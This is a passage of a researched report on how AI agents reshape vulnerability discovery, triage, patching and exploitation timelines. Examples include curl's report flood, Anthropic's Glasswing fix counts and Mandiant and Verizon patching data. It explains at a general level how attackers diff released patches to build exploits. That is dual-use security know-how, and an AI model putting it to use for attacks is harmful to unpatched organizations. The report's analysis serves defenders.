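The overlap between independent searches would give an estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, of which 40 are the same. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all the flaws, for a total of about 200. Two teams using similar models would overlap more than chance predicts, so the true total would be higher than this estimate. If the estimate kept falling over several years, even as the teams changed models, the supply of flaws would probably be shrinking.

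The age of the faulty code would help explain a change in the flaws agents find. If agents stopped finding flaws in ten-year-old code but kept finding them in code from last month, the stock of old flaws would be shrinking and new code would have become the main source.

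## Checking reports and writing fixes

Reporting a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer has checked the report, fixed the code and released the fix. The maintainers of curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, describe this work in unusual detail. Billions of people use curl every day, mostly through other software that contains it.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's longtime maintainer Daniel Stenberg describes how the project handles a security report. Someone on the seven-person security team usually replies within an hour. Several members then test the reporter's example and decide whether the problem affects security, which takes a few hours to several days. If it does, they agree on a severity with the reporter and write a first patch.

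For a minor flaw, they put the fix into the public code without mentioning security, so that it gets tested before the next release. For a serious one, they wait until about 48 hours before the release to add the fix, so that attackers have less time to notice it. They also write an advisory that lists the affected versions and the change that introduced the flaw, and they warn the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the release.

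Agents now do part of nearly every step. The table shows how the work divides, mostly going by curl's experience.

| Step | What agents can do | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Supply an input or script that triggers it | Deciding whether it is a security problem |
| Judge severity | Suggest a rating | Setting the rating |
| Find the cause | Point to the faulty code and explain it | Checking the explanation |
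| Write a fix | Propose a patch | Correcting or rewriting the patch |
| Check that nothing breaks | Run tests and comment on the change | Approving the change |
| Release | Draft the advisory | Choosing the date, adapting the fix to older versions, publishing |

### From bad reports to too many good ones

At first, most of the AI-generated reports that curl's maintainers received were false, and a false report takes far longer to refute than to write. curl stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1, 2026, partly to discourage false ones, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of February 12 that some still arrived.

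Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the slop was no longer a problem by April. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI, and many of the other reports described real bugs that didn't affect security. But reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. In May, Stenberg wrote that more than one was arriving a day and that he was working longer hours than ever before (quoted in Willison's *The pressure*, 2026). During one stretch in October, about ten arrived every day (Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026).

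The team is finding real flaws through the better reports. By mid-November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's blog, about as many as in the five years before September 2025. But about 85% of reports still turned out not to be vulnerabilities, and a detailed, credible report takes more work to reject than obvious nonsense because a maintainer has to investigate it.

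Suppose, using invented times, that checking a report takes one hour and fixing a confirmed vulnerability takes four. If the team confirms 15% of reports, it checks 6.7 reports for each vulnerability and spends 10.7 hours on checking and fixing. An agent that cut the fixing time to one hour would lower this total to 7.7 hours. If reporters instead filtered their findings well enough to double the confirmation rate, the total would fall to 7.3 hours, with fixing still taking four. A patch generator alone may therefore not relieve a maintainer much.

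Since October 26, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports and describes the key maintainers as close to their limit. Over 90% of recent submissions were clearly below high severity, so the change covers most of the work. It also lets attackers read about these flaws before a fix exists, a risk the team accepted because it could no longer keep up in private.

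### Project Glasswing

Anthropic ran into the same shortage of human labor on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public for lack of strong enough safeguards against misuse. The partners, including Cisco and Cloudflare, build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic added more partners in June (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*) and merged the project with another access program in October (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

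Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which tested the same model, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

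Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own search of open-source projects, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes totals on a dashboard. The model's candidate flaws go to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November 2 the firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

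| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

In May, Anthropic wrote that finding flaws had become easy and that progress now depended on people's capacity to check, report and patch them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it was also "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The outside firms had checked only 17% of the November candidates, and at least 28,000 had neither been checked by them nor sent directly to a maintainer. Many maintainers therefore haven't yet seen what the model found in their code.

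### How many flaws were fixed

VulnCheck's November review of the project was much harsher. It used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the counts as 217 findings marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers and 193 waiting to be reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure" and notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November.

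The ledger undercounts fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the dashboard lists 629 patched findings, of which the ledger marks only 217 as fixed. In the period when the ledger gained 15 fixes, the dashboard gained 208. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs it could attribute to Anthropic, which also suggests an undercount, although a CVE doesn't always mean that a fix exists.

Deliberate delay probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic withholds a finding's project and identifier until a disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. A flaw that a maintainer fixed in October could still be missing from the public details in early November. The figure of 629 may itself be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, and Anthropic has to search for those fixes with Claude.

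Recent reports explain only part of the remaining backlog. More than half of the 5,087 reports went out after early September, so many maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond. But Anthropic had already reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Even if all 629 known patches were for these flaws, 61% of the flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the early reports were probably duplicates, but even if a quarter were, almost half of the rest would still have had no known patch.

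Known patches cover 12% of all the reports, well below the 30% bad case in the earlier repair-share model. That share should rise as maintainers work through the newer reports, and some reports will turn out not to need a fix. But a patch helps only the users who install it.

The ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's other main criticism instead takes them as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) offers better evidence for this worry, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

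Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The comparison probably exaggerates Claude's tendency to rate severity too high, because Anthropic first reports the findings that look most serious. The sample therefore contains many findings that Claude rated too high and few that it rated too low. But maintainers receive that same sample, and they have to correct the ratings before they can decide what to fix first.

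Businesses seem to fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source volunteers fix the ones Anthropic reports. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. At that time, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses working on their own code, without having to coordinate with an outside volunteer. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not publish how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many of the patches worked. Still, the businesses fixed far more flaws with a weaker model, which suggests that organization and staffing mattered more than the model.

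### Sending reports without checking them first

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that skips the outside firms and sends findings directly to projects that sign up. *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. The service therefore moves the checking to maintainers with spare capacity and does little for those with none.

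curl joined because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in it (Stenberg's weekly email of November 14, 2026). On November 5 the team received 45 findings at once, with scripts to reproduce them and, in many cases, proposed patches. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the last had the matter backwards: its proposed patch would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

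Ninety-one percent of the reports described something worth fixing, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The second figure is lower partly because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate by citing an earlier count from curl, in which 19 of 34 findings were rejected. But Anthropic's rate covers only findings that the outside firms have checked, and the scanner's findings do not go through that check.

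The 41 real problems still meant a lot of work for the maintainers, and 11 remained open when Stenberg wrote. Another 25 findings, all rated low, arrived in early December, and the team put them off until after its next release. For that release, the team already had to document 19 CVEs and adapt 43 patches to older versions of curl, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026. Stenberg is considering leaving the program if the findings stay this trivial.

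Stenberg was much happier with Aisle, a company whose engineers spent about a year searching curl with their own AI tools. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits them with accurate reports and 35 CVEs, more than anyone else has found in curl. Aisle's staff also wrote several dozen changes to the code. KIberblick describes a smaller program in which it checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Neither case is a controlled comparison, and KIberblick is describing its own work, but in both cases skilled people did much of the checking before the maintainers saw anything.

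Funding could pay for more help with checking reports and writing fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The credits can pay for checking candidate vulnerabilities and drafting patches, but not for a maintainer to spend another day a week on reviews.

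### Patches that pass the tests

An agent's patch can pass a test and still leave the vulnerability open or block legitimate use. In the upload library example, a patch might reject any file name that contains the characters for moving up a folder. This would block the file name in the report, but an attacker could send the same characters in encoded form if the server decodes names after the check. A stricter patch might allow only unaccented letters and digits. That would probably fix the vulnerability, but parents couldn't upload a file with a hyphen in its name.

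The tests of agents described earlier produced both kinds of failure. In the Endor Labs test, at least two thirds of the working patches were still insecure. In the experiment by Balassone and colleagues, more than half of the machines that agents patched lost some availability. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did much better. The tasks and models differed greatly, so none of these results is a general success rate for AI patches.

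curl's experience falls somewhere in between. Some of the patches that came with the 45 findings were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Commercial tools keep a person in charge as well. Claude Security, Anthropic's product for businesses, can draft a patch for each finding, but SecurityWeek reports that a human must approve any fix before deployment.

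Review can therefore become the slowest step once agents write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted didn't rise. This is encouraging, but the revert rate reflects only the problems that people notice. A patch that leaves a flaw in place breaks nothing visible, so it could easily go unreverted.

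A company can also order its employees to review more, which an open-source project can't do with volunteers. After a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand what they were submitting, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests. Its maintainers use AI tools to help review changes, but they still approve every one themselves.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

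Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most memory errors, which would leave maintainers with fewer reports to check. Agents have made the rewriting cheap. Stenberg's blog describes a Rust version of curl that somebody produced with agents in about three weeks, reportedly for $8,600. In those weeks, the maintainers of the original fixed a little over 200 bugs that the copy still had. Someone would have to keep the copy up to date for years, and open-source projects lack the labor to do that.

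The benefit of a memory-safe language also depends on the project. Stenberg estimates that one would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026, or 17%. By contrast, most of the public CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, though this is partly because an agent can easily confirm a crash.

A second way is to prove mathematically that the existing code doesn't have a particular bug. A person or an agent first writes a precise statement, such as "no input of up to 1,000 bytes makes this function read outside its own memory". The agent then writes a proof, and a small, trusted program checks each step. The proof covers every input in the statement, not only those somebody has tested. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody needs to read it, however long it is, so a human reviewer can concentrate on whether the statement is the right one to prove.

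Formal verification used to take far too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that made the property false.

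The guarantees are narrow. The proof for a RISC-V chip library, for example, rules out crashes from memory errors only in single-threaded test programs built from the library, and only on inputs up to a set size. A proof about memory also wouldn't stop a school portal from showing one family's grades to another, because the portal can do that without a memory error. Somebody would have to state the access rule precisely and prove separately that the program follows it.

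A proof also applies only to the version of the code it describes. curl's maintainers merge about 11 changes a day, and at that pace an agent would have to keep repairing the proofs. The checker could accept the repaired proofs automatically as long as the statements stayed the same. If a change altered what the software was supposed to do, a maintainer would have to review the statements again.

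## The race between installing a fix and exploiting the flaw

A software fix protects a school only after the school installs it. Until then, releasing the fix may put the school in more danger, because anyone can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. The administrator has to install the update before an attacker works out how to exploit the flaw and finds the school's server.

### What a fix gives away

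In the upload library example, an attacker who doesn't know about the flaw has to search the whole library for it. Once the fix is released, the attacker can compare the two versions and see three new lines that reject certain file names. Those lines point to the faulty function and the kind of input it mishandled. With open-source code, the comparison takes a single command. Companies that sell software often release it only in compiled form, so an attacker has to compare machine code and work out what the changes do. This is slower, but the methods are well understood.

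A release can contain hundreds of changes, few of which concern security. The attacker has to find the security fix, construct an input that reaches the faulty code, and exploit the flaw to do something useful, such as running a program on the server. Agents suit this work because they can quickly test an input on the versions from before and after the fix. If only the old version misbehaves, the input has very probably triggered the repaired flaw. CyberGym scores agents with the same test.

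Researchers automated part of this process long before language models could do it. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from the updates that fixed them. They warned that when a vendor releases an update gradually, the first recipients can use it to attack everyone still waiting. Their method didn't work for every flaw. A coding agent is more flexible because it can read almost any code and try another approach when one fails.

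Google's researchers think attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. According to Greig, they think attackers may now find it easier to use AI to turn published fixes into exploits than to look for new zero-days. One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent built by Hacktron AI had found. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. That gives a school very little time to install the fix, but Google's account doesn't establish that these groups used AI to write their exploits.

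### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known average time-to-exploit, measured from a patch's release. The figures below come from two Help Net Security articles, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Year | Average first exploitation |
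|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days after the patch |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days after |
| 2023 | 5 days after |
| 2024 | 1 day before |
| 2025 | 7 days before (estimate) |

The average can be negative only because it includes zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, seven of them 20 days before the patch and three of them 20 days after. The average is −8 days, although nobody exploited any flaw 8 days before its patch. If attackers get faster at studying patches and exploit the last three flaws after only 5 days, the average falls to −12.5. It would also fall if they had used the seven zero-days for longer before anyone noticed. Administrators can respond to faster exploitation of patched flaws by patching sooner, but that doesn't help against longer use of zero-days.

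The average seems to have fallen from 5 to −7 days because attackers started earlier relative to the patch. An increase in the share of zero-days could also lower the average, but the share probably changed little. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant analyzed for 2023, or 70%. For 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days, and Google counted 127 exploited flaws in total. If the two counts come from the same records, the zero-day share was about 71%. A few zero-days that went unnoticed for a long time could also have lowered the average a lot.

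AI can't explain most of the decline since 2018, because the average had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, when no coding agent could do this work reliably. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

The dates are also approximate because victims and researchers often don't publish the date of first exploitation, or give only a month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Mandiant therefore calls its numbers conservative. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) explains that Mandiant's count of zero-days also leaves out products that their makers no longer support. A school with such a product may never get a patch to install, however quickly its staff work.

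VulnCheck's figures suggest a slower race. Garrity reports that among the flaws VulnCheck first identified as exploited in the first half of 2026, 23.4% had been exploited on or before the day their CVE was published, down from 28.9% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120.

The two measures differ so much partly because they cover different flaws. Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered flaws disclosed in that year, which leaves out those that attackers first exploit years later. VulnCheck includes old flaws if the first evidence of an attack is recent. It also measures time from when the CVE was published and reports a median, so a few very early or very late attacks have little effect on the result.

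The 80-day median is mildly encouraging because, for half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit, even a slow team may have more than two months to install the fix. But evidence of exploitation can surface long after the attacks begin, and administrators can't know in advance which flaws will allow that much time.

The number of exploited flaws has risen this year, reaching 141 by the end of August. Google attributes the rise to attackers rapidly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". If so, more of the danger now comes after a patch comes out, when installing it quickly can help.

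Installing a patch quickly can help even with a zero-day, because attacks usually continue after the patch is released. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint as zero-days in 2025, and three more groups began exploiting them after the patches came out. Mandiant's average counts only the first attack, so it omits later attacks that a prompt update would have stopped.

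### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Attackers got ahead of the fix for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let someone run code on a server without logging in. The PHP team scheduled emergency updates for 14:00 UTC on October 21 and kept the details under embargo until then.

According to Amazon's account, quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), one of the company's decoy systems recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the release. The attempt came from an address belonging to a commercial anonymization network, and Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. More attempts followed between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on October 21, and the differences among them suggested several attackers. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that, on a second network of decoys,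 the first request that looked like an exploit came about 16 hours before the fix.

These attackers can't have learned of the flaws from the patch, since nobody had released one. OffSeq describes the flaws as leaked. Agents that quickly compare the old and new versions of software therefore don't explain the early attempts. An administrator who installed updates the minute they appeared would still have been four days late.

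Amazon was unsure whether any of the attempts would have succeeded against a real system, and OffSeq's decoys could record attempts but not confirm that they worked. The first confirmed success in Tsai's account was against a decoy run by Adel Karimi of Perplexity, and Karimi's evidence is dated October 24. The time-to-exploit for PHP2Shell is therefore −4 days if the first attempt counts as exploitation, but about +3 days if only a confirmed success does.

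Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches, but successful mass attacks remained elusive, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Tsai relays one explanation from the computer scientist Steve Bagley. The exploit depends on reaching the same slot on the server repeatedly, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order of the slots. The exploit works much better on a test machine because it has no other visitors.

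Attackers who were more determined did get through. On October 25, researchers at the company Dream found traces of a campaign, apparently Chinese and AI-assisted, that had taken full control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in the servers' operating system. Twenty-five is a small number for software that runs most of the web, but the count excludes victims who never noticed the attack.

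Fast attacks are common after ordinary disclosures too. Amazon's CJ Moses reported attempts to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. The security company ELLIO describes mass exploitation of another flaw, wp2shell, within 48 hours of the patch, but most attackers did little more than probe. Of 241 source addresses, 190 tried to inject commands, 33 went on to extract data or the database's structure, and two tried to create administrator accounts. The attackers who went furthest concentrated on a few targets. A school that still hasn't installed the patch after two days has therefore probably been scanned, but may not yet have been broken into.

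### How long organizations take

Verizon's annual study of data breaches has some of the best data on how quickly defenders patch flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and about 13,000 organizations. For flaws in CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), the median time to full patching was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

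Verizon's researchers, quoted by CyberScoop, describe the 43-day median as the time for a flaw "to be fully patched by detection". This suggests that the count starts when a scanner detects the flaw in an organization, which may be some time after the patch's release. "Fully" is also a high standard, because a flaw stays open if even one machine is missed. If organizations fully patched only 26% of the flaws, 43 days is probably the median for just those flaws, and the typical wait across all flaws would be longer.

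The amount of patching work grew much faster than the number of people could have, so administrators had not necessarily become slower or more careless. CISO Platform reports that the median organization had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11. Security Point Break (2026) gives totals for all vulnerability instances, where an instance is one flaw on one machine.

| | Year before | 2026 study | Change |
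|---|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws to patch, median organization | 11 | 16 | +45% |
| Share of KEV flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% | −12 points |
| Vulnerability instances | 296 million | 527 million | +78% |
| Instances "proactively" fixed | 49 million | 63.7 million | +30% |
| Fixed instances as a share of all instances | 17% | 12% | −5 points |

Organizations fixed about 15 million more instances than the year before, but the share they fixed fell from 17% to 12% because the total number of instances grew by 231 million. To keep the share at 17%, they would have had to fix about 87 million in total. Both years' real shares may be higher if "proactively" excludes some repairs, such as those made after an attack.

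The KEV figures suggest that organizations can fix a fairly constant number of flaws each year. The median organization had 11 flaws to fix in the first year and 16 in the second. If it fixed the average share, 38% and then 26%, it fixed about four each year, and the number left open rose from about seven to about twelve. This estimate is rough because the median organization may not have fixed the average share, but it fits the earlier example of an administrator who has time for three repairs no matter how many flaws an agent finds.

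Verizon gives the same explanation: "there are often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time" to patch them all. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that 31% of breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years.

All these data end in October 2025, before the strongest agents existed and before the number of published flaws doubled, so they can't show how agents have since affected either side. If instances and fixes each kept growing at their earlier rates for another year, the share fixed would fall to about 9%. Agents could lower that share by finding more flaws, or raise it by installing some of the fixes.

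### Why installation is slow

An administrator first has to know that the school has the faulty software. District staff may not realize that the parents' portal contains the upload library, or that an old server in a closet runs PHP. An agent can save them a lot of tedious work by comparing the software on the machines it has access to with a list of faulty versions. But it can't search a machine that nobody has told it about, and forgotten machines are likely to be the oldest.

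Next, the administrator tests the update, perhaps by installing it on a copy of the portal and checking that parents can still log in, upload forms and see grades. An agent can write and run such tests, but a small district may not have a copy to test on. If a company runs the portal, the district has to wait for the company to install the update.

Many updates also require a restart, which is harder to arrange when other systems depend on the machine. In Tenable's analysis of KEV flaws, more than half of affected machines remained unfixed in nearly every product category. Development tools had the highest share of unfixed machines, followed by hypervisors and remote management software. A hypervisor runs many virtual machines on one physical computer, so restarting it can interrupt all of them unless staff move them to another computer first.

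There may be no update for old software. PHP2Shell affects versions back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. The PHP team released fixed versions in only four recent series, and OffSeq also lists source code fixes for three older ones. Anyone running a still older version has to move their website to a newer version of PHP, which may not run code written in 2012. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated PHP.

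Workarounds can give defenders more time to patch, but they have drawbacks. Before the release, one developer suggested blocking the kind of web request that carries file uploads. On a school portal, this would have stopped parents from submitting medical forms. When someone proposed a milder setting, PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that patching was the only real mitigation.

Larger organizations often require approval before anyone changes an important system, and some allow changes only during a monthly maintenance window. These rules protect them from careless updates but can leave an available update uninstalled for weeks. A school's only system administrator can approve an update without a meeting but still has to find a free evening to install it.

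An update that needs two hours of work can easily take 43 days, because it spends nearly all that time waiting. Whether agents help therefore depends on the reason for the wait. Suppose that nine updates arrive in a month and the administrator can install ten. In a standard model of a queue, where updates arrive at random and installation times vary, the average time from arrival to completion is

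*T* = 1 / (*capacity* − *arrivals*) = 1 / (10 − 9) = 1 month

If an agent does half the work, capacity rises to 20 updates a month and *T* falls to 1/11 of a month, or less than three days. Doubling the administrator's capacity cuts the delay by more than 90% because most of the delay was time spent waiting behind other updates.

If the updates were waiting for a monthly maintenance window, doubling capacity would save almost no time. It would also help little if new updates arrived at a rate that grew as fast as capacity, or if the team was already so far behind that the backlog kept growing. Verizon's figures suggest that many organizations are in that last position, where an agent that doubled capacity might only stop the backlog from growing.

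### The cost of haste

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike meant the update to help its software detect new attack techniques. A mistake in the update made the software read memory it shouldn't have, and because the software ran deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check for such updates had a bug and missed the mistake. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many machines that had already installed it could no longer start normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

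The CrowdStrike outage shows how a fast automatic system can spread a mistake before anyone notices it, although the update that caused it didn't fix a vulnerability. CrowdStrike had sent this kind of update to all its customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of the software. The company later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

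An update can also be malicious. According to Moses, Amazon has linked several recent compromises of popular open-source JavaScript libraries to North Korea. A program that installs every new version immediately would install the malicious ones too. Waiting a few days gives other people time to discover the problem.

For the most dangerous flaws, however, waiting is usually much riskier than installing the update immediately. Suppose an update has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage that costs a district $20,000, and waiting a week would eliminate this risk (these numbers are invented). Waiting then saves $100 on average. If a break-in would cost $500,000, it's better to install immediately whenever the week's delay adds more than 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. The delay will often add more than that if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and it's in an internet-facing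 server, but it won't for most published flaws, since attackers exploit only a small share of them.

If agents raise the chance of an attack in the first week, more flaws cross this threshold. An administrator who used to install most updates at the end of the month would then have to install more of them immediately and accept more outages.

### What automatic installation achieves

The simplest way to save labor is to let software install its own updates. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied how millions of Windows computers received patches for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs. Programs with automatic updates had significantly shorter median patch times. Even so, in the median case, at most 14% of vulnerable computers were patched when an exploit appeared.

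This is good evidence that automation helps with programs such as web browsers, where an update rarely disturbs anything else. The study is old, though, and didn't cover servers, where an update is more likely to need a restart or break another system. Microsoft has reduced the need for restarts with hotpatching, which changes a program while it is running. On supported versions of Windows, it cuts planned restarts for security updates from twelve a year to four.

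Organizations can also have a provider install fixes for them. By October 22, a day after the PHP release, the hosting company DreamHost reported that it had installed the updates across its entire network. A school with a website there didn't have to find somebody to install them, as it would have if it ran its own server. Providers have staff on call, know which versions they run and can test an update once for thousands of customers. But a bad update can take all those customers offline at once, so providers have good reason to test carefully.

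Agents could automate updates on systems that ordinary update programs can't handle. An agent could read the release notes, find every affected server, test the update on a copy, install it at night, check the main functions and restore the old version if something failed. The last step matters most because it turns many bad updates into short interruptions. But an agent can't always restore the old version. Many of the machines in the CrowdStrike outage couldn't start, so an agent running on one of them couldn't have repaired it. Some updates also change a database's format so that the old version can't read it.

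There is much less evidence on how well agents install fixes in practice. Tenable advertises an AI system that coordinates repairs, but its post doesn't report how much faster customers patch with it or how often something breaks. The closest test is still Balassone and colleagues' experiment, in which agents often disrupted the machines they patched. Those agents had to work out a repair in 15 minutes, though, and installing an official update should be easier. A useful trial would have current agents patch a few hundred ordinary business servers for several months and compare patch times and outages with those of a human team.

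Releasing updates in stages only partly resolves the conflict between speed and safety. If 1% of machines receive an update on the first day and the rest follow over a week, a mistake like CrowdStrike's does about a hundredth of the damage before someone can stop it. But as Brumley and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can also get the update on the first day, and then has the rest of the week to attack machines that haven't received it. The faster attackers' agents work, the riskier long stages become. Stages of a few hours would still catch an update that crashes computers immediately, but they would miss subtler problems.

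### An attack on day four

A simple model can show how much faster patching would help against attacks like those on BeyondTrust's software, which began within four days. Suppose an organization has ten affected machines and fixes each one independently at a constant rate. Verizon's median of 43 days refers to full patching, so it describes when the last machine gets the update. For that to take 43 days in the median case, half of the machines must get the update within about 11 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is then

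*E* = 2^(−*t*/11)

The table also shows what happens if the organization patches twice or ten times as fast.

| First attack | Exposed at present speed | At twice the speed | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day or earlier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 60% | 8% |
| Day 14 | 41% | 17% | under 1% |
| Day 30 | 15% | 2% | under 1% |

If the attack starts on day 4, doubling patching speed reduces the share of exposed machines from 78% to 60%. If it starts on day 30, the same improvement removes most of the remaining 15%. Moderately faster patching therefore helps a lot against slow attackers but much less against fast ones. If agents cut the time attackers need from a month to four days, an organization that doubles its patching speed in response still sees its share of exposed machines rise from 15% to 60%.

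The model is probably too optimistic. It measures both the time to install the fix and the time to exploit the flaw from the day of the patch, although the organization may detect the flaw later, and it leaves out the many flaws that organizations never finish fixing. Testing also delays the first installations, so few machines may have the update after four days. But an exposed machine isn't necessarily compromised, since attackers don't reach every target on the first day.

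An intruder may also need only one exposed machine. At the present patching speed, the chance that at least one of the ten is still exposed on day 4 is nearly 100%. It stays above 99.9% if patching is twice as fast and falls to 57% if patching is ten times as fast.

The order of repairs can therefore matter more than the average speed. Suppose only two of the ten machines are reachable from the internet. If the administrator updates those two on the first day and the other eight at the usual pace, an outside attacker who arrives on day 4 would need another way into the network, such as a stolen password, before using the flaw against the six machines that still have it.

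## What agents do for low-skill attackers

Exploiting a flaw within days of its patch used to take a skilled person. Low-skill attackers had to wait until someone published or sold a working exploit, which gave slow organizations some extra time to install the patch. If agents can do the skilled part of the work, many more people could attack a school in the first week after a patch. Researchers measure this effect as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary tools alone.

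### A trial with chatbots

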